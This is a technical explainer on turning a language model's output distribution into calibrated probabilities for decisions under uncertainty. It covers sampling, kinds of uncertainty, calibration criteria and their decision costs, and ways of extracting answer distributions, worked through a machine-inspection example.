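# Using a language model's output distribution as calibrated uncertainty for decisions

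## What a model's output distribution is, and what a decision needs from it

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every reply it could give to a prompt, such as a question. These probabilities make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. The software around the model uses them to pick a reply, so someone who asks the same question a hundred times gets a spread of replies. If 80 of the 100 replies blame a worn bearing for an engine failure, the model gives that answer with a probability of about 80%. Doctors, engineers and investors often have to act before they know the facts, and to do so they need the probability that an answer is true. Whether the share of replies giving an answer can serve as that probability depends on how the model's developers trained it and on what the question asks for.

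### How a model produces a reply

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever the reply contains so far. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, write the next-token probability of token $v$ at step $t$ as

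$$P_t(v) = \frac{\exp z_t(v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp z_t(v')}$$

where $z_t(v)$ is the token's score. The software then samples: it picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The loop ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

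The probability of a whole reply is the product of its next-token probabilities. In *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, Aziz and Eikema give an example using a question about the *Sesame Street* puppets, "Who pushed Big Bird?" In their illustrative tables, "it" has a probability of 0.15 as the first token. After "it", the token "was" has 0.25; after "it was", the token "Elmo" has 0.2; and the end marker then has 0.7. The reply "It was Elmo" thus has a probability of 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.00525, or about one in 190. Even an unremarkable reply normally has a low probability like this, because the total is spread over so many possible wordings.

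Users can also change the distribution before sampling, usually by setting the temperature. The software divides every score by this number before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values sharpen them, and higher values flatten them. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 move to about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and to about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. "Temperature 0" usually means always taking the most probable token. Some samplers also discard improbable tokens. Anyone who wants the model's own probabilities has to sample at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, which Sun and Zhang call unbiased sampling.

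### From many draws to an answer distribution

A draw is one reply, sampled independently of the others. Aziz and Eikema picture nine draws for the Big Bird question. Five of them name Elmo, in wordings such as "Elmo did it" and "It was Elmo"; three name Grover and one names Oscar. Counted as exact texts, the draws hardly repeat. Counted by meaning, they give Elmo 56%, Grover 33% and Oscar 11%, which is a rough estimate of the model's answer distribution: the output distribution after texts with the same meaning count as one answer. In symbols,

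$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\phi(y)=a} P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ runs over possible texts, and $\phi$ is the rule that assigns each text to an answer $a$.

Grouping texts that give the same answer can change which answer is most probable. In Aziz and Eikema's table of whole replies, the most probable single text is an empty one, at 0.0085, ahead of "Elmo did it" at 0.0060, but the three Elmo texts add up to 0.0120. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which answer a text like "probably heads" should count towards. No single answer fits well, because the text itself describes a distribution.

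If sampling is unbiased, each answer's share converges, with more draws, on the probability that the model gives that answer to the prompt. This probability describes the model, but the decision depends on whether it is also evidence about who pushed Big Bird.

### What a decision needs

In decision theory a choice under uncertainty has three ingredients: the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a loss for each combination of action and state. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set this out for two states, 1 and 0. If state 1 has probability $p$, the expected loss of action $a$ is

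$$L(a,p) = p\,\ell(a,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(a,0)$$

where $\ell(a,1)$ is the loss from action $a$ in state 1, and $\ell(a,0)$ the loss from it in state 0. The rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. Philosophers more often count in gains than in losses, and to prefer the option with the greatest expected value is the orthodox rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

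Suppose a doctor puts the probability of an infection at 30%. Leaving an infection untreated has a loss of 50, in whatever unit the doctor uses for harm. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of 10, and the other two combinations have no loss. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 10 = 7 for treatment and 0.3 × 50 = 15 for waiting, so the doctor should treat, although the patient is probably healthy. If the drug were harsher and treating a healthy patient had a loss of 40, the expected loss of treatment would rise to 28, and waiting would be the better choice even though the probability of infection would still be 30%.

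So a decision needs a probability for each state that matters to it, not just the most likely state. "No infection" is the best single guess in both versions of the case. A doctor with only that guess would have sent the first patient home, even though the expected loss from doing so was more than twice that of treating. The same calculation applies to deciding whether to stop a machine for inspection when one in five such machines is faulty. A collapsed distribution, in which nearly all draws give one answer although the evidence leaves others possible, can therefore do harm even when that answer is the most likely.

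Sun and Zhang give an example of how a model's choices can misrepresent changes in its output probabilities. A model chooses between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies, and always outputs the more probable one. Pampers then cuts its price. If the probability of Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the choice switches to Pampers, and an analyst who sees only the choices would wrongly conclude that the model is very sensitive to price. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the choice is still Huggies, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the price cut had no effect.

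### Four things a spread may represent

A model assigns probabilities directly to sequences of tokens and, as Aziz and Eikema point out, has no separate variables for ambiguity, missing knowledge or differences in wording. An 80–20 split may therefore represent different things, each with its own standard of correctness, and the probabilities alone don't show which.

A model may split its probability among several answers because of uncertainty about a fact. Wagner and Abend discuss the question of when Mark Bils was born. There is one right date, and a spread over several dates would represent incomplete knowledge of it. For a decision, the probability of each date would have to match how strongly the available evidence supports it. Testing this takes many questions. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% should be right. When the evidence settles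 a question, all the probability should go to one answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the Eiffel Tower is in", which has a single correct continuation.

A spread can also reflect chance in a future event. In another example from Lovering and colleagues, someone reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The distribution has to match the chances the prompt implies, 49.7% for blue and 50.3% for red, so even a model that knows exactly what is in the bag should assign probability to both colours.

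Uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to ignorance is called epistemic. An essayist in Scientific American asks for the probability that a coin will land heads, then flips it, peeks, covers it and asks again. Most people repeat "50–50", with some reluctance, although the randomness is gone and only their ignorance remains. The expected loss is the same in both situations, since $p$ is one half in each, but the difference matters to someone who could look at the coin before deciding. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, warn against relying too heavily on this distinction because it conflates the source of uncertainty with whether anyone can reduce it. For instance, variation among human annotators is usually considered irreducible, yet clearer guidelines can reduce it.

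People also disagree, and a spread may represent that. Asked "Should we have guns at home?", an example from Baan and colleagues, different people give different answers, and no answer key exists. The natural target is the share of each view in some population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) has a name for a model that meets it, "distributionally pluralistic": the model is as likely to give a response as the reference population is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the condition as

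$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

with $P_M$ for the model, $P_H$ for the humans and $g$ for the group in question. Somebody has to choose the group first, and $P_H$ is itself an estimate from a limited number of observations. Where the group agrees, a narrow distribution is the correct one.

The share of people who hold an opinion is easy to mistake for the probability that the opinion is true. Wagner and Abend, drawing on a survey of American adults, imagine a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" with "round" in 80% of draws, "flat" in 10% and "not sure" in 10%. A pollster could use those figures, but 10% is an absurd probability that the planet is flat. Because the same question can be used to estimate either quantity, the user has to know which one the model's distribution approximates before using it. Opinion is at most evidence in a decision about the physical world.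 It is the uncertain state itself only in decisions that depend on what people think, such as whether to launch a campaign or a product.

Last, the user may have asked for randomness. In another of Lovering and colleagues' cases, the request is for a number drawn uniformly from 2 up to but not including 5, so 2, 3 and 4 should each come up a third of the time. This distribution has to match the instruction. It doesn't reflect uncertainty about the world, so a decision-maker can learn nothing about the world from its spread.

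An ambiguous question also produces a spread of answers. Baan and colleagues give the example "The fish is ready to eat", which may describe a meal or a hungry animal. Samples that follow different readings answer different questions, so their proportions mean little until someone clarifies the prompt.

### Information and behaviour

An output distribution can serve as information or as behaviour. In the first case, a person or program collects many draws, calculates the share of each answer and then decides. In the second, a user asks once and gets a single draw. A distribution that works well for one use may work badly for the other. Suppose one in ten people believed the Earth was flat, and a model's answers matched that split. A researcher could estimate the split from a thousand draws, but a user who asked once would have a one-in-ten chance of getting a confident statement that the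 Earth is flat, with no sign that most draws would contradict it.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a user asks a model to predict the next toss. If the model always answers "heads", it is right 70% of the time. If it answers "heads" in 70% of draws and "tails" in the rest, it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model that aims for accuracy should therefore put all its probability on "heads", but then its draws won't reflect the 70%. Wagner and Abend infer that draws can be expected to match an event's probability only if the model's estimate is correct and its replies are distributed in proportion to that estimate, instead of always giving the best guess. Question-answering systems usually aim for accuracy, which conflicts with the second condition.

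The output distribution we can reasonably expect from a model depends on what the prompt asks for. Lovering and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities should match the numbers in its context. That is reasonable for their marble sentence, which is a story the model has to continue. If the prompt had asked for the best guess at the colour, the model would be right to answer "red" every time, even with 99 red marbles and 98 blue ones.

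A model can avoid the conflict by stating its uncertainty in the reply. Aziz and Eikema's preferred answer to the Big Bird question is that it was probably Elmo, with a small chance that Grover or Oscar did it. Such a reply serves a user who asks only once, and it can be the same in every draw without losing information. "Probably" can convey 80% if the reader knows it means about that, though a number is clearer. Identical draws are a problem only when they all flatly assert one answer despite mixed evidence. Wagner and Abend consider a stated probability, one that the model writes in its reply, the theoretically sound way to get event probabilities from a language model, short of training a separate estimator. They do not claim that current models necessarily do it well.

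Training affects which of these patterns to expect. A pretrained model, or base model, has learned only to predict the next token of text, and its training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the frequencies in that text. Its draws differ from the frequencies of real events because they reflect what writers choose to mention, and writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A post-trained model is a pretrained model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, please raters or earn rewards. Each reward is for a single reply, so the reward alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best reply, although developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution. The reward therefore pushes the model toward giving its best guess every time, which creates a different gap between its draws and how often events occur.

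## Stating the decision and the calibration it requires

A gap between a model's draws and the frequency of real events is harmful or harmless depending on the decision someone uses the draws to make. The first step is therefore to write down the decision's states, actions and losses. These determine how accurate the probabilities have to be, and in what respect.

### The inspection example

An operator can stop a machine for inspection or let it run. Stopping costs 10, whatever condition the machine is in. Running costs 100 if the machine is faulty and nothing if it isn't. If the probability of a fault is $p$, the expected losses are

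$$L(\text{stop}) = 10, \qquad L(\text{run}) = 100p + 0\,(1-p) = 100p$$

Running is worse than stopping when $100p$ is more than 10, so the operator should stop the machine when the probability of a fault, $p$, exceeds 10/100 = 0.1. This threshold is the loss from stopping divided by the loss from running a faulty machine. If the loss from stopping were 30, the threshold would be 0.3.

The operator will often stop machines that have no fault. Among 100 machines that each have a 15% probability of a fault, about 85 are fine, but stopping all 100 costs 1,000, while running them all costs about 1,500.

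In the cases considered here, 20% of the machines are faulty. An operator who knows only this figure expects to lose 20 per machine by running it and 10 by stopping it, so the operator stops every machine. An operator who knew the condition of each machine would stop only the faulty ones and lose 2 per machine on average. Information about individual machines is therefore worth at most 8 per machine.

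The share of a language model's draws that answer "fault" can serve as the forecast. If the model has collapsed to always answering "no fault", that share is zero and the operator runs everything.

### What calibration means

A forecaster, in what follows, is any source of probabilities, whether a person or a program. For an event that either happens or doesn't, Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a forecaster perfectly calibrated if

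$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v$$

for every value $v$ that occurs as a forecast. Here $x$ is what the forecaster knows about a case, $p(x)$ is its forecast, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Among machines with a forecast of 30%, for instance, 30% have to be faulty.

Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same case. One may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the other at 30%. Gopalan and Hu see no contradiction in this, because the forecasters group days differently. A calibrated forecast equals the frequency of the event among all the cases that receive that forecast, and a forecaster with better information could divide those cases further.

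With more than two states, a forecast is a list of probabilities $q$, one for each state. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls a forecaster distribution calibrated if, among all cases with the forecast $q$, every state $s$ occurs with the frequency $q(s)$:

$$\Pr(s \mid \text{forecast} = q) = q(s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

### Why a calibrated forecast can be trusted

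Suppose the operator sees the forecast and nothing else. Any way of acting is then a rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to each possible forecast. A short proof, which Simeone gives in terms of gains, shows that no such rule beats taking the forecast at face value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(q), s)] = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_s \Pr(s \mid q)\,\ell(\delta(q), s)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_s q(s)\,\ell(\delta(q), s)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\min_a \sum_s q(s)\,\ell(a, s)\Big]$$

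The first equality groups the cases by forecast. The second holds because calibration makes the actual frequencies in each group equal to the forecast ones. The inequality holds because no action has a lower expected loss in a group than the best action for that group. The right-hand side is the loss of an operator who acts as if every forecast were true, so no other rule has a lower loss.

Since the second equality replaces actual frequencies with forecast ones, the operator can also calculate the average loss beforehand. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call these two guarantees "no regrets" and "no surprises". They hold for any loss function, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the user's. The same rain forecast can serve one person deciding whether to carry an umbrella and another deciding whether to hold a party outdoors,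 even if their thresholds differ.

Both guarantees are averages over many cases. They don't promise anything about a particular machine.

### Why calibrating the top answer isn't enough

For questions with several possible answers, researchers often check only the most probable one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define this grade, which goes by the name of confidence calibration, as

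$$\Pr[\,Y = \arg\max \hat p(X) \mid \max \hat p(X) = \beta\,] = \beta$$

where $\hat p(X)$ is the forecast and $Y$ the true answer. Among the cases whose top answer has a probability of 60%, in other words, that answer is right 60% of the time. The condition leaves open how the forecaster divides the other 40%.

For some decisions everything depends on that division. Suppose that all the faults occur in the noisier half of the machines, so that 40% of the noisy machines are faulty and the other 60% are sound. For each noisy machine, a model gives the following forecast:

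| State | Forecast | Actual frequency | Loss if run | Loss if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 60% | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless wear | 40% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Fault | 0% | 40% | 100 | 10 |

The top answer is "sound", at 60%, and it is right 60% of the time, so the model passes the test. Under the forecast, running has an expected loss of 0, so the operator lets the machine run. The actual expected loss of running is 0.4 × 100 = 40, compared with 10 for stopping. Checking the top answer on more machines would never reveal this error.

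Zhao and colleagues show that confidence calibration covers decisions where the decision-maker either names an answer or says "I don't know", with a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for any wrong answer, and a fixed value in between for "I don't know". These losses fit a quiz reasonably well, but not the inspection example, where calling a faulty machine sound leads to a far larger loss than calling a worn one sound.

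A stricter grade, classwise calibration, tests the probability of each state separately. It would catch the error above, because the model forecasts a 0% chance of a fault for machines that are faulty 40% of the time. It is also sufficient for the inspection decision, whose losses depend only on whether there is a fault. But suppose that running a machine with a bearing fault costs 100 and running one with a leaking seal costs 20. The expected loss then combines two probabilities, and errors that average out in separate checks of each probability can still put some machines on the wrong side of the threshold.

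Distribution calibration covers every decision, but it requires a lot of data because it means comparing forecasts with outcomes for each list of probabilities the forecaster can produce. The number of such lists can grow exponentially with the number of states, so Zhao and colleagues consider distribution calibration generally infeasible.

### Decision calibration

Their alternative is to demand accuracy only where it could affect a decision. They fix a set of loss functions and call a forecaster decision calibrated for that set if

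$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim \hat p(X)}[\ell(\delta(\hat p(X)), \hat s)] = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^*(X)}[\ell(\delta(\hat p(X)), s)]$$

for every loss function $\ell$ in the set and every rule $\delta$ that would be optimal for some loss function in the set if the forecasts were true. The left-hand side is the average loss that a user computes from the forecasts. On the right is the average loss under the true probabilities $p^*$. For the noisy machines the two sides are 0 and 40.

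A user whose loss function belongs to the set knows the average loss in advance and wouldn't do better with a decision rule meant for another loss function in the set. If the set contains all loss functions with a limited number of actions, the data needed grow only polynomially with the number of actions and states. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that corrects an existing forecaster to meet this standard.

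With a very small set the definition has a gap. If it contains only the inspection losses, the equation tests only the machines that the operator would run, because stopping costs 10 whatever the outcome. Forecasts of 15% for machines that are never faulty would pass, even though the operator would stop those machines for nothing. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, use a slightly stronger version with a separate test for each action. Among the cases where the forecast makes action $a$ the best choice, the average forecast has to equal the actual frequencies:

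$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is best under } f(X)\}\,(Y - f(X))\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The inspection example needs two such comparisons, one for the machines with forecasts below 0.1 and one for those above.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for a user who knows only that a forecaster passes these tests, acting on its forecasts as they stand has the best worst case over all patterns of outcomes compatible with the tests. This guarantee is weaker than the one from full calibration. Suppose that the machines below the threshold have forecasts of 4% and 8%, in equal numbers, and that their actual fault rates are 12% and 0%. Both the forecasts and the fault rates average 6%, so the forecaster passes. Running all these machines loses an average of 6 per machine. Stopping those with the 4% forecast and running the others would lose only 5, but an operator who knows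 only the test result has no reason to try this rule, which would lose more in most situations.

Sometimes a user knows only that the forecasts are right on average over all machines. The rule with the best worst case is then to ignore the individual forecasts and act on their average. Here the average is 20%, so the operator stops every machine. If the forecasts are known to be right on average within bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, the rule is to act on the average forecast in each band.

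Kiyani and colleagues also measured how much such caution reduces utility, using another partial guarantee that ordinary regression training provides. In a staffing decision based on bike-rental data, the cautious rule had an average utility of 0.463 under normal conditions, against 0.474 for taking the forecasts at face value. When they rearranged the outcomes to hurt the face-value rule as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious rule had the higher utility, 0.412 against 0.393. Both differences are small, so a user who can get a decision-calibrated forecaster loses little by not using the cautious rule.

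### How much a calibration error can cost

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much an error matters. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Among $T$ forecasts, let $n_i$ be the number with the value $q_i$, and let $\hat q_i$ be the frequency of the event among those. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i n_i\,|q_i - \hat q_i|$$

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that ECE can be a poor guide to losses. In their example, half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6. The event happens 20% of the time after a forecast of 0.4 and 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.6, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least one half loses nothing from this miscalibration, because correcting the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8 would leave each on the same side of 0.5.

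The operator with a threshold of 0.1 loses nothing either, since all four numbers are above it. If stopping costs 30, however, the threshold is 0.3. The operator then stops the machines with a forecast of 0.4 at a cost of 30 each, although running them would lose only 20. This loses an extra 10 on half the machines, so the average loss from miscalibration is 5.

In a decision with a single threshold, then, an error matters only if the forecast and the actual frequency lie on opposite sides of the threshold. In the inspection example, such an error adds a loss of $100\,|\hat q - 0.1|$ per machine. The noisy machines have a forecast of 0 and a fault rate of 0.4, so the operator loses 40 per machine instead of the 10 that stopping would have cost, an extra loss of 30.

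Hu and Wu turn this idea into a measure called Calibration Decision Loss, or CDL. For a given decision, they compute how much the average payoff would rise if someone replaced every forecast with the actual frequency behind it. CDL is the largest such increase over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and it stands in a fixed relation to ECE:

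$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

The upper bound limits the loss from miscalibration in every decision. Losses in the inspection example range from 0 to 100, so with an ECE of 0.02 for the probability of a fault, miscalibration can add at most 100 × 2 × 0.02 = 4 to the loss per machine. The lower bound means that there is always some decision where miscalibration adds at least the square of the ECE to the loss.

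Where the loss falls between these bounds depends on how the errors are spread. If an event always happens and the forecast is always 0.99, all the errors occur at the same forecast value, and every one of them affects a decision whose threshold is between 0.99 and 1. CDL is then of the same order as ECE. Suppose instead that 10,000 forecasts fall into 100 equal groups, spaced one percentage point apart, and that each forecast is one percentage point too high. The ECE is again 0.01, but Hu and Wu calculate that the CDL is at most 0.0008, because any one threshold lies between forecast and frequency in very few of the groups.

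These bounds apply to the probability of a single event. Simeone notes that for questions with many answers, the commonly reported ECE covers only the top answer. By that measure, the model in the table above has an ECE of zero but still costs the operator 30 per noisy machine. To guard against that cost, the operator needs the ECE for "fault".

Gopalan and colleagues point out that, in general, no finite sample is enough to estimate CDL. Forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, so a given value may occur only once in the data, and a single outcome reveals little about the frequency behind it. The researchers therefore limit which corrections count. If corrections must be order-preserving, meaning they never move a lower forecast above a higher one, we can efficiently estimate how much the best correction would save. Requiring only that corrections be smooth doesn't help.

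They also prove that isotonic regression, a long-established method for fitting an order-preserving correction, gives nearly the best correction of this kind for all loss functions at once, so whoever corrects the forecasts needn't know what they will be used for. Order-preserving corrections can't fix some errors, however. In the earlier example, machines with a forecast of 4% were faulty more often than those with 8%, and no order-preserving correction could lead the operator to stop only the machines with a forecast of 4%.

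### Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative

A forecaster that gives every machine a 20% chance of a fault is perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the machines are faulty, but it can't distinguish the faulty machines from the working ones. The operator who relies on it stops them all and loses 10 per machine. Another forecaster gives 80 out of 100 machines a 5% chance of a fault and the other 20 an 80% chance. If 4 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 are faulty, it is calibrated too. The operator runs the 80, losing 400 on the 4 faulty ones, and stops the 20, losing 200, for an average loss of 6 per machine. According to Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, calibration is usually said to make predictions trustworthy, and accuracy to make them useful.

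A somewhat miscalibrated forecaster can be a better choice than a calibrated one if it is more informative. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) consider a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain and is calibrated. The other gives 100% on 99% of the rainy days and 0% on 99% of the dry ones. On the remaining days it gives 49% or 51%, but rain follows the 49% forecast 51% of the time and the 51% forecast 49% of the time. The second forecaster is therefore miscalibrated, yet people who use it do at least as well in every possible decision as people who use the first.

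Miscalibration can also cancel the advantage. Suppose a forecaster gives the noisy half of the machines a fault probability of 8% and the quiet half 1%, when the actual rates are 40% and 0%. The forecaster separates the two groups correctly, but both forecasts are below 0.1, so the operator runs every machine and loses 20 on average, twice as much as with the uninformative 20% forecast. If the forecasts are corrected to 40% and 0%, the operator stops only the noisy half and loses 5 on average.

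Feng and colleagues propose the informativeness gap for comparing two forecasters when neither is calibrated. It is the largest payoff advantage one forecaster has over the other across all decisions, when the decisions are put on a common scale and users take the forecasts at face value. CDL is the special case that compares a forecaster with a corrected version of itself. The gap can be positive in both directions, in which case the better forecaster depends on the decision. Someone with only one decision to make can more easily apply both forecasters to the same past cases and compare the average losses.

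Some decisions need only a correct ranking. Derr and colleagues discuss an early-warning system in Wisconsin that predicts whether pupils will finish high school on time and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. Its probabilities were not calibrated, even on average within each category, but pupils in the high-risk category did graduate least often. A school could use that ranking to decide whom to help first, but it would need calibrated probabilities to decide whether the help is worth its cost.

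### Calibration depends on the cases

Since calibration is an average over all cases with the same forecast, it can hide large errors in a subgroup. Suppose that, of the 80 machines with a forecast of 5%, the 4 faulty ones are all among the 8 oldest. Running those 8 machines loses 400, while stopping them would cost 80. The proof still holds, because it covers only rules based on the forecast alone, and a rule that treats old machines differently also uses their age. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease forecast that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history. A stronger condition, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups. Somebody has to choose the subgroups, and the data have to include enough cases from each.

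A forecast can also lose its calibration when the cases change. If the operator moves to a plant where only 5% of the machines are faulty and keeps using the 20% forecast, stopping each machine loses 10, while running it would lose 5 on average. Simeone distinguishes this change in how often each state occurs from a change in what is observed in a given state, as when a new type of bearing makes fault-free machines noisy. For a language model, the cases are the questions people ask it. Calibration measured on trivia questions is weak evidence about its forecasts for machine faults, so the operator needs to test it on machines like those to be inspected, with a record of which were faulty.

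## Getting a distribution over answers out of the model

To test a model on past machines, the operator first needs the model's forecast for each one. There are three ways to get a forecast: read the probabilities the model gives to listed options, sample many replies and count the answers, or ask the model to write its probabilities down. These methods can give quite different figures for the same machine.

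### Reading token probabilities

Suppose the prompt describes a machine, lists the options "A. Faulty" and "B. Sound", and ends with "Answer:". The model computes its next-token probabilities once, and the operator looks up those of "A" and "B". They usually add up to less than 1, since a reply can also begin with "The" or "I". *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applies softmax to the option letters alone, which amounts to dividing each letter's probability by their total:

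$$\hat P(a) = \frac{P(t_a \mid x)}{\sum_b P(t_b \mid x)}$$

where $t_a$ is the letter of option $a$. If "A" has a probability of 0.06 and "B" 0.34, the division gives a fault probability of 0.06/0.40 = 0.15, so the operator should stop the machine. The undivided 0.06 is below the threshold of 0.1 and would have let it run. The other 0.60 belongs to replies that begin differently. If they all went on to report a fault, the model's probability for that answer would be 0.66.

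*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) therefore keeps texts that match no option as a separate category. If the errors in the measured probabilities add up to $e$, and the texts that express one of the options have a total probability of at least $m$, the errors in the rescaled probabilities add up to at most $2e/m$ over the options. A total error of 0.03 can grow to 0.075 if $m$ is 0.8, and to 0.30 if $m$ is 0.2.

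Even when the reply's first token is a valid option letter, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with "A" but answers C. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small and now old model, the most probable letter differed from the answer in the written reply 51.4% of the time. Users can reduce the problem by prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the reply so that a letter naturally comes next.

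Models that reason in writing before they answer pose a further difficulty. Their answer probability is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ they could produce:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

A letter's probability after one reasoning text is only a single term, $P(a \mid x, r)$. If the text concludes that the bearing has failed, this term will be close to 1 for "faulty", even if most other reasoning texts would have ended differently. The operator therefore has to sample several reasoning texts.

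Options of several tokens take more work because the user has to multiply the next-token probabilities along each one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 runs of the model. Synonyms also split an option's probability. In Dixon's medical example, one prompt gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total probability for an urgent case is 0.60 both times.

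The order of the options also affects their probabilities. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes this to uncertainty among the top choices combined with a bias towards certain positions. If so, the effect is largest in uncertain cases, where a decision-maker most needs the probabilities. The usual precaution is to rotate the options so that each occupies every position once and average the results, though each additional ordering requires another run. If "faulty" gets 0.16 when listed first and 0.06 when listed second, the average is 0.11.

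This method also needs log-probabilities, which most commercial providers return only for the few most probable tokens, according to Huang and colleagues. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used the top 20 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The probability of an option missing from such a list is unknown, so users shouldn't record it as zero. Providers can remove token probabilities or the temperature setting from one model to the next, so users have to check the documentation for the exact version they call.

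### Sampling and grouping by meaning

Sampling works without token probabilities. The user sends the same prompt $N$ times and assigns each reply $y_i$ to an answer $\phi(y_i)$. An answer's share of the replies estimates its probability, the total over all texts that express it:

$$P(a \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\phi(y_i)=a]$$

Suppose the operator gives a model some vibration readings, asks about the machine's condition and draws ten replies:

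| Answer | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "No fault", "The machine is fine", "Nothing is wrong", "It is sound", "All normal" | 50% |
| Harmless wear | "Normal wear", "Slight wear, no action needed" | 20% |
| Fault | "The bearing is failing", "Worn-out bearing" | 20% |
| No answer | "Can't tell from these readings" | 10% |

All ten replies are worded differently, so counting exact texts would give each one a probability of 10%. Grouping the replies by meaning gives a fault probability of 20%, or 22% if the operator leaves out the reply without an answer. The expected loss is therefore 20 or 22 for running the machine and 10 for stopping it.

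The grouping rule can hide disagreement. A program that matched replies by the words "wear" and "worn" would group the two harmless cases with the worn-out bearing. If it labelled that group a fault, the total share for a fault would rise to 40%.

Grouping can also create disagreement. A common method uses a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and groups two replies if each implies the other. "The bearing is failing" implies "The machine has a fault", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict version of the test counts them as different answers even though both call for stopping the machine. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho) averages the implication probabilities of the two directions. For this pair the average would be near one half, so whether the replies were grouped would depend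 on the chosen cut-off.

For a decision, it is safer to define the groups by the states in the loss table before looking at the replies. Drawing more replies can't reveal a mistake in the grouping rule because, as Dixon points out, each repetition reproduces the mistake.

Many researchers condense the spread into one number, semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed it as a way to detect answers that a model has made up. The formula is

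$$H = -\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,\log P(a \mid x)$$

The entropy is zero if all replies mean the same thing and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. With natural logarithms, the table above has an entropy of 1.22. If the operator counts harmless wear as sound, which does not affect the decision, the entropy falls to 0.80.

Entropy can be high even when the model knows the subject. Park and Cho give the example of asking for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Several methods are valid, and each forms its own group of answers, which raises the entropy. A decision also requires the distribution itself, because entropy is the same whether a machine's fault probability is 20% or 80%.

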